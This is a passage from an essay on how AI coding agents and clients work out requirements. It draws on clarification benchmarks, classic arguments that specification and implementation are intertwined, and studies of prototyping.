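Agents can save users time by looking for answers themselves before asking. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six, some of which the code could have answered, and gained little extra information. DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that the person reporting the problem often wouldn't know.

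Some gaps become visible only after the agent starts work, so asking every question at the start would miss them, though it would mean fewer interruptions. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and only 11% when it had just the task description. For example, a request for "overcrowded" schools looks clear until the agent finds that no column defines the word.

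Agents can do worse when they ask questions throughout the work. When Li and colleagues let agents alternate between questions and coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. For now, agents seem to do best when they study the available material, ask their questions and then build, but that order works only if the client already has the answers.

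### Intent that forms during the work

In *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued that nobody can finish a specification before the implementation begins. One reason is that the available technology may force a change to the specification. For example, a stack stored in a fixed-size array can hold only a limited number of items, so the specification then needs a rule for what happens when the stack is full.

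Their other reason is that building something suggests new possibilities. A programmer adding a search command to a text editor might reuse an existing routine that also supports wildcards, so that "c*t" finds both "cat" and "coat". The client may then want wildcards in the specification. If asked about them beforehand, the client might have had no opinion, or said no and later changed their mind.

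Peter Naur made a related argument in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). In his view, a programmer's main product is an understanding of how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how it could change. He thought documents and code could not fully convey this understanding. He described a team extending another team's compiler. They had the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the original programmers, yet several of their proposed additions would have ruined the design. The original programmers saw this at once and found simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

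If Naur is right, some of what clients and programmers need to know from each other can't be put into a list of answers. He also claims that nobody can rebuild such an understanding from documents alone. That claim is too strong for the few cases behind it, and agents have since rebuilt large programs from code and tests. But the rule about private pages that vinext lacked fits his argument well, because the developers of Next.js had learned it from past incidents.

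There is better evidence that people discover what they want by looking at results. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade language model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to change those criteria, sometimes because they saw an output they had not imagined. The researchers concluded that people can't settle all their criteria before they see any outputs.

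The original conversations behind SWE-Clar offer less direct evidence for the same conclusion. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. Clients may have had some of these later requirements in mind from the start, but they may have formed others only after seeing part of the work, and no opening question could have recovered those.

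### Do quick prototypes help?

Agents can now build a working version in minutes, so a client can react to software instead of a description. Suppose the club's secretary asks for a button that exports the members to a spreadsheet. The secretary opens the file, sees people who left years ago, and realizes the export should include only current members. A prototype like this helps with intent that doesn't exist yet, because it gives the secretary something to form an opinion about.

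It helps much less with what the secretary can't see. The spreadsheet looks the same whether only the secretary or anyone on the internet can download it. A 1984 experiment found a similar pattern in software built by people. In *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt had seven teams build the same small program. The three teams that started with a prototype needed 45% less effort, and their programs were easier to learn and use. The four that started with a written specification produced somewhat more robust programs with more coherent designs.

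A prototype can also shape the preference it is supposed to reveal. A developer who wanted separate pages may accept an endlessly scrolling page because it is already there and works well enough. Showing two versions that differ in one visible choice would make the alternative harder to overlook. This applies TiCoder's method to screens instead of test cases, and it has the same limit, since the developer can choose only between versions the agent builds.

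So prototypes reduce the problem for visible features and postpone it for the rest. The agent also has to work out what the client's approval covers. The secretary who likes the second version of the spreadsheet has approved leaving out former members, but probably not the rule for who may download the file. Unless somebody records that distinction, a later agent can't tell which features it has to preserve.
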